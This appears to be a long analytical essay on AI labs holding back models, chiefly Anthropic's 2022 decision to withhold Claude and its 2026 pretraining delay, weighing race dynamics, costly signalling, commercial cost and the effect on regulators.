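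The next decision was aimed directly at capabilities. In September, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly so that work on their risks could keep up. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. On 30 November he announced in a second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

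The stated purpose was to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. No security incident prompted the decision, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

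Anthropic has held back finished models several times, but this is the only decision in the series in which it postponed building one. The model will arrive six weeks later if nothing makes up for the lost time. But researchers can use the delay to plan a better training run, and the chips reserved for it can be used for other work. The delay to capabilities is therefore between zero and six weeks.

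Anthropic took other steps that limit how much of the time it can make up. It moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as Roger Dearnaley points out in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. It also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research to make later models more capable. The 14-day rule addresses the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thinks AI itself probably accounts for around 80% of the acceleration.

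Amodei also wants a law that would make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic waits now. The difference shows roughly how much more delay he will accept if his rivals have to wait too.

#### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day rule.

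The prospectus of 26 October partly answers the first objection. In it, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay the pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to guard better against theft. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and accepts that Anthropic rescheduled something. But the prospectus can't show that the company would have been ready to start in November. Large training runs are often delayed for ordinary reasons such as late chips or faulty data, and a company that was going to be late anyway could describe the delay as caution.

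Anthropic's prospectus mentioned the decision in a list of risks, beside a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its competitors. Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic presented the decision to the public as evidence of leadership in an essay. The essay is weak evidence of motive because announcing restraint won general praise, so the prospectus deserves more weight.

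Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, according to the Associated Press story. The rise can't be read as approval of the delay, because the compiler of a widely used share index was adding the company at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy. But there was no sign that shareholders saw the delay as a serious loss, and a small sacrifice is a weak signal. Anthropic also continued to release products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November.

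Unlike the public, an outside evaluator could look at the original schedule and the records of which jobs ran on which chips. Anthropic promised in September to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Zvi reports that neither company has yet given evaluators everything the promise implied, partly because both want to protect their trade secrets. Until an evaluator confirms the dates, rivals have to rely mostly on Anthropic's word.

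#### What rivals did

On the day Amodei's essay came out, which was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published a statement signed by Altman and Brockman, "People must remain in control of the future". In it, OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment. As Tech Trenches notes, the statement set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce it. It therefore didn't commit OpenAI to any delay that can be compared with Anthropic's six weeks.

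Two statements published on the same day can't be reactions to each other unless the companies had talked beforehand. A fairer test is what rivals did after 26 October, when they could read about the delay in the prospectus. The Associated Press story mentions no company that had slowed down in response. OpenAI had held back a model in September because of poor safety results, but that was before the prospectus came out.

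So far OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise about evaluators, which means giving up some privacy and accepting some inconvenience. No company is known to have matched the delay, which would slow its progress. One would expect this from companies that want to look as responsible as their rivals without falling behind them. It is still early, though, and a company that decided in November to postpone a training run might not say so for months.

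### What the cases suggest about 2022

Fear of misuse and fear of a race lead to different kinds of restraint. A company worried about misuse can test a model, add filters or warn the people at risk, and then release it whether or not rivals have released theirs. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, and Anthropic did it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mythos. A company worried about a race cannot remove the danger on its own. It stops holding back when a rival launches, as Anthropic did in the winter of 2022. Google stopped holding back LaMDA for the same reason, although it had originally cited safety. If Anthropic had held Claude back mainly because its testing was incomplete, as one of Amodei's later accounts partly suggests, ChatGPT's launch would not have been a reason to release it.

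The cases also cast doubt on the value of secrecy. Word of both the 2022 Claude and Mythos got out before Anthropic announced them. Rivals soon also heard why Mythos was restricted, and OpenAI adopted a similar restriction. In 2022, OpenAI heard only that Anthropic had a chatbot, and it apparently rushed to release its own. This fits the theoretical result that restraint works better when rivals know about it. Two cases can't prove that openness made the difference, though, particularly since a hacking tool gives everyone a reason to be careful that a friendly chatbot doesn't.

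Other developers took between ten weeks and about eight months to match what Anthropic or OpenAI had, and in 2022 OpenAI did not need to catch up. So holding back Claude could plausibly have delayed the race by a few months, but a delay of a year or more would be out of line with every other case.

| Case | Why the company held back | Who knew | How soon rivals matched it | What ended the restraint | What it suggests about 2022 |
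|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Misuse | Everyone, from the first day | 189 days | OpenAI's staged plan, with no strong evidence of misuse | Half a year is possible if rivals must first build the model |
| Claude 3 and the disputed promise, 2024 | Reluctance to push the frontier | People who spoke to Amodei | 70 days, by GPT-4o | Anthropic's own release | A private promise can't reassure rivals |
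| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Biological weapons | Staff, until Bloomberg's report | Not known | Almost a week of tests | A specific safety question has an end point that a fear of racing lacks |
| The promise to pause, 2023 to 2026 | Missing safeguards | Everyone | Does not apply | Anthropic dropped it and cited competitors | Restraint that depends on rivals lasts only as long as theirs |
| Mythos, 2026 | Cyberattacks | A few outsiders after a leak, then everyone | About eight months, by GLM-5.3 and only in hacking | New safeguards, after two to four months | Open restraint need not provoke a rushed launch |
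| Training delay, 2026 | Security and alignment | Investors in October, everyone in November | Too early to tell | Due to end in January 2027 at the earliest | Rivals can't rely on a delay that nobody outside can check |

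## What the months gained were worth, and what they cost

If withholding Claude delayed the race, it probably did so by a few months at most. Anthropic did useful safety research in that time, but it could have done nearly all of it with Claude on sale. The decision also gave the company a reputation for caution, which helped it with safety researchers and legislators, though no rival is known to have held back a product as a result. Anthropic lost less by waiting than it once seemed, but the wait may have given governments less time to prepare.

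### Research on unreleased assistants

In 2022 Anthropic published three substantial papers about assistants that the public couldn't use. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* came out in April. Paid online workers chatted with models of up to 52 billion parameters and repeatedly chose the better of two replies. Anthropic trained a second model to predict those choices and used its scores as the reward for training the assistant. The team repeated the process about once a week with fresh conversations and published the data.

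*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* followed in August. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Workers tried to make models of three sizes say harmful things, and Anthropic released nearly 39,000 of their attempts. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, but plain models and models that were only instructed to behave well did not.

*Constitutional AI*, from 15 December, described a way to train a model with fewer human judgments. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer against a written principle and rewrote it. Anthropic then trained it on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and Anthropic used its choices in place of human judgments about harm, though people still judged which replies were helpful.

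Anthropic needed an assistant for all three projects, but it didn't need to keep that assistant from the public. The April paper came out before Amodei made his decision that summer. Anthropic could have hired people to attack its models even if the models were already on sale. Constitutional AI is the most likely to have benefited from the delay, because Anthropic finished it during those months and a launch would have taken time from a staff of about 50. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to do this work too, since a company preparing to sell an assistant needs a cheap way to make it harmless.

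A release might even have helped the research. Within days of ChatGPT's launch, users were sharing ways to get around its rules. A free website with a million users could probably have collected 39,000 attacks much faster than Anthropic's paid workers did, though some of those users would have meant harm. The delay may have brought some findings forward by weeks or months, but it's hard to name a finding that depended on the delay.

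### The delay as a costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the idea of costly signals to AI and described four kinds. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how a powerful country might reassure its adversaries, defines the same four by when the sender incurs the cost and whether the sender's later conduct matters. The examples below come from the CSET report.

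| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change the cost? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Building facilities for testing |
| Installment costs | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Continuing checks on AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, the sender can earn some of the cost back | Investing in models that people can interpret |

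Imbrie and colleagues used Claude as an example of installment costs, because Anthropic had accepted a loss of future revenue that it couldn't offset. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, they wrote that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to cause. They contrasted this with the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's long account of the model's risks. Researchers had liked the card, but ChatGPT's launch four months earlier had overshadowed it as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety. By then, Google had created a "green lane" to speed up product reviews.

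Holding back Claude doesn't fit the category of installment signals well. By Patell and Guest's definition, the sender of such a signal incurs later costs whatever it does, whereas Anthropic could have stopped losing sales on any day by releasing Claude, though it couldn't regain the chance to be first.

Patell and Guest also doubt that such sacrifices can demonstrate restraint, because an aggressive actor who expects a large enough gain later will make them too. They have in mind a country on its way to overwhelming power, but a company that hoped to dominate the market might also give up a few months of sales to win trust. A promise with a penalty for breaking it would have been better evidence of Anthropic's intentions, but Anthropic made no such promise in 2022.

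The bigger problem is that nobody outside Anthropic could see its restraint while it mattered. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, defines a signal as any observable output that others can use to form beliefs about a company and decide how to act. By that definition, Anthropic sent no signal until it described its restraint in March 2023, too late to affect OpenAI's launch. Constantin reports that Anthropic later refused to serve firms controlled from China. That refusal is easier to read as a signal because rejected customers notice it while it is still in force.

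Imbrie and colleagues thought Anthropic withheld Claude to promote norms of responsible development across the industry. No norm of waiting developed, and there is no published account of a company holding back a chatbot because Anthropic had. The safety policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published followed Anthropic's written policy of September 2023, not its decision to withhold Claude.

The signal had more effect on other audiences. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate hearing that AI able to "create large-scale destruction" could exist as soon as 2025. Altman and others had given similar warnings, but, according to TIME, many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible because he had withheld Claude.

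That credibility has since weakened. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, as saying the company was abandoning the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She had long thought Anthropic focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms, so the change confirmed a view she already held. People who had trusted the company face a more general problem that Patell and Guest describe, which is that a signal can be honest when it is sent and later become a poor guide because the people in charge and their aims change.

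### Altman's objection to the report

The best-documented response at OpenAI was Altman's complaint about the CSET report. Helen Toner, one of its three authors, was CSET's director of strategy and an OpenAI board member. Altman met her a few weeks before the board fired him in November 2023 and objected that the report criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. In an email seen by The New York Times, he told colleagues that he had reprimanded her and that the report was dangerous while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner defended it as an academic analysis.

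Altman then tried to have Helen Toner removed from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*. The Decoder, relying on an anonymous source quoted by The New Yorker, reports that he spoke to the directors one at a time. When they compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. In *OpenAI: Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner accuses him of lying to the directors. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. He returned to his job within five days of being fired, and Toner left the board.

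The report may have been only a pretext for trying to remove Toner. Willison (2023) quotes the writer Gwern's view that removing her would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors. In that case, what the report said about Claude hardly mattered. If Altman minded the comparison, Anthropic's delay had at least embarrassed him, but he responded by going after Toner for drawing attention to it.

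### The commercial cost

Amodei said on the 2026 podcast that by waiting Anthropic had "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI", according to NDTV. TIME estimated in May 2024 that the decision had likely cost the company billions of dollars, but gave no breakdown. OpenAI did win the consumer lead, and press reports put its annualised revenue at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2023. The sales Anthropic had missed by May 2024 therefore can't have been worth billions, so TIME's estimate makes sense only as a loss in the company's value.

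Both estimates assume that Anthropic could have kept any lead it won. ChatGPT became the name most people associate with chatbots, so launching first probably had some value. But Anthropic might have been unable to serve millions of users, and it would have faced GPT-4 within months. A launch limited to approved customers would not have given it a lead among consumers.

Anthropic's later success makes the loss look smaller. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog essay from 2026, notes that a funding round in May valued the company at $965 billion, against about $852 billion for OpenAI. By November Anthropic had priced its shares for sale at $83 each, and Singh called it a $1.5 trillion company. If waiting had cost Anthropic $4 billion, that would have been roughly the company's whole value in 2023, but less than 0.3% of its value by late 2026.

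Waiting may still have had a cost, since Anthropic might be worth even more if it had taken the consumer lead. But the company may have recovered part of that cost through its reputation, which attracts researchers and reassures business customers. If so, holding back Claude would be closer to a reducible cost than an installment cost, and weaker evidence of how much Anthropic was willing to lose. According to Singh, the founders have told investors that they are prepared to make such a decision again. That is easier to say now that the first one has turned out well.

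### Whether caution costs a company its influence

A company that holds back might lose the money and standing it needs to influence others. Rosenstock points out that companies can signal good behaviour without changing much, while more demanding signals may be incompatible with competitive success. Over time, the companies willing to make sacrifices for caution could shrink or disappear, leaving those that weren't. According to an online commenter in 2023, an Anthropic employee said the company wanted to stay near the frontier so its research would remain relevant.

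Anthropic's early history gives this worry little support. When Amodei testified in 2023, his company was the smallest, youngest and least well financed of those building frontier models, according to TIME. Its safety policy, which larger rivals followed, also came before its commercial success. Anthropic did have a strong model and people who understood it, and it lost neither by withholding Claude from the public. By May 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion. A longer delay might have been different, because a company without sales eventually struggles to pay for chips.

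Success didn't make Anthropic's commitments any firmer, either. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* follows the promise to pause from 2023, when the company was valued at about $4 billion, through September 2025, when it was valued at $183 billion, to February 2026, when the promise was removed and the company was worth $380 billion. The essay doesn't claim that the rising valuation caused the change, but the sequence should discourage a safety company that expects to be able to show more restraint once it is rich.

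### Less warning for governments

Withholding Claude may also have delayed the attention from regulators that TIME credits to ChatGPT. Within a year of ChatGPT's launch, the US Senate had questioned both Altman and Amodei, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and Britain had hosted the first international summit on AI safety. In June 2023, the European Parliament added rules for the models behind chatbots to the AI law that the European Union had proposed in 2021. If Claude had caused the same alarm in the summer of 2022, some of this might have happened a few months sooner.

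Whether that would have helped depends on how much a launch also speeds up AI itself. In the simple model used earlier, capability grows at rate r₀ before the race and r₁ after it, so a race that starts d months later delays any given level of capability by d(1 − r₀/r₁). Suppose governments begin to prepare only when the first popular chatbot appears. They then start d months later, and the time they have before that level arrives shrinks by

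d − d(1 − r₀/r₁) = d × r₀/r₁.

For a four-month delay, governments lose:

- four months of preparation if the race doesn't speed up progress
- 2.1 months if progress becomes 1.9 times as fast
- 1.3 months if it becomes three times as fast.

Safety researchers who already know about the danger don't need a launch to start work, so in the middle case they gain 1.9 months. Under these assumptions, withholding a model helps researchers but hurts governments, and the tradeoff is worst when the race has little effect on progress.

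The argument's assumption that officials wait for a launch before responding is weak. Anthropic could have shown Claude to governments privately in 2022, though a demonstration by an unknown startup would have been less persuasive than a product that legislators' families were using. A quiet launch to a few business partners wouldn't have alarmed governments either, so withholding it would not have deprived them of a warning.

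Earlier attention also doesn't guarantee lasting rules. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was signed. If the order had started four months sooner, it might have produced four more months of safety reports. Governments that notice a powerful technology may also decide to promote it. Public attention in 2023 brought AI companies investors as well as regulators, and a launch probably couldn't have attracted regulators without also attracting investors.

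### Overhang and gradual release

OpenAI has a general argument against holding models back. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023, Altman wrote that releasing successively stronger systems gives people and institutions time to understand them, adapt and write rules. He argued that building up capabilities in secret makes the eventual release a bigger shock. He was also concerned that if unused chips pile up before very capable AI arrives, it could then improve suddenly, whereas a chip shortage would limit how fast it improves.

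Claude's own overhang would have been small. At the pace Epoch AI measured for the period before progress accelerated in 2024, four months of private progress amounts to about 2.8 points on its capability index, compared with 7.2 points between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT reached the public first, so the jump people felt came from GPT-4 rather than Claude. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it. If Claude had been released in August 2022 and become popular, people would have had more than twice as long to get used to chat assistants before GPT-4 arrived.

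The case for gradual release counts against Anthropic's decision, but it depends on each release not speeding up the next. If a launch makes every rival hurry, releases come closer together and people have less time to adapt to each. OpenAI was concerned enough about this to hire forecasters before it released GPT-4. The GPT-4 system card says they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce acceleration. OpenAI still launched in March 2023, after eight months of safety research and other preparation. It is unclear how much the forecasts influenced the date.

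The argument about chips has held up less well. ChatGPT's success encouraged companies to buy more chips, and in February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production. He would be unlikely to do that if he mainly feared an excess of computing power.

The practical case for gradually releasing products like the chatbots of 2022 is still strong. Users found faults in ChatGPT, Bing and Galactica that their developers had missed or underrated, and the harm was limited. The case is weaker for a model that can break into computers, because the first users to find its dangerous abilities may be people who want to misuse them.

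### How much credit Anthropic deserves

People in AI safety argued about the decision online soon after Anthropic described it in March 2023. Its defenders said that startups normally build the best system they can, generate publicity and rush to market. Anthropic had resisted doing this, although a launch would probably have brought it investment. They also said that Anthropic shouldn't be blamed for the release of ChatGPT, because OpenAI chose to release it, even if a rumour about Claude had put pressure on the company.

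The sceptics doubted that the restraint had achieved much, since news of Claude seemed to have reached OpenAI anyway. Some thought that knowing something is possible is often most of what a competitor needs to copy it. Others agreed that Anthropic had behaved well but thought the two companies' rivalry was accelerating AI, whatever either intended.

One defender ranked a developer's options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most:

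1. building nothing
2. building a model and keeping it completely secret
3. building one that competitors hear about
4. publicising it with demonstrations
5. releasing it to customers.

Anthropic aimed for the second option and apparently ended up with the third. Another commenter accepted the ranking but warned that an action can be very bad even when worse ones were available. Much of the disagreement is about which alternative to compare Anthropic with. It looks restrained compared with a company that would have launched Claude at once, but much less so compared with one that never built it. Anthropic answers the second comparison by arguing that safety research needs powerful models. That argument is about the value of the whole company, and what Anthropic did in 2022 can't settle it.

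A 2024 forum post about Claude 3 listed pretraining, tuning with human feedback, safety testing and product development as the places where a rival could save time if it launched three months earlier than planned. A company trying to beat a strong competitor can't cut much from the first two without ending up with a worse model, so testing is likely to suffer. OpenAI's rush in November 2022 fits this. Its model was already trained, so most of the time saved must have come from testing and preparation for public release.
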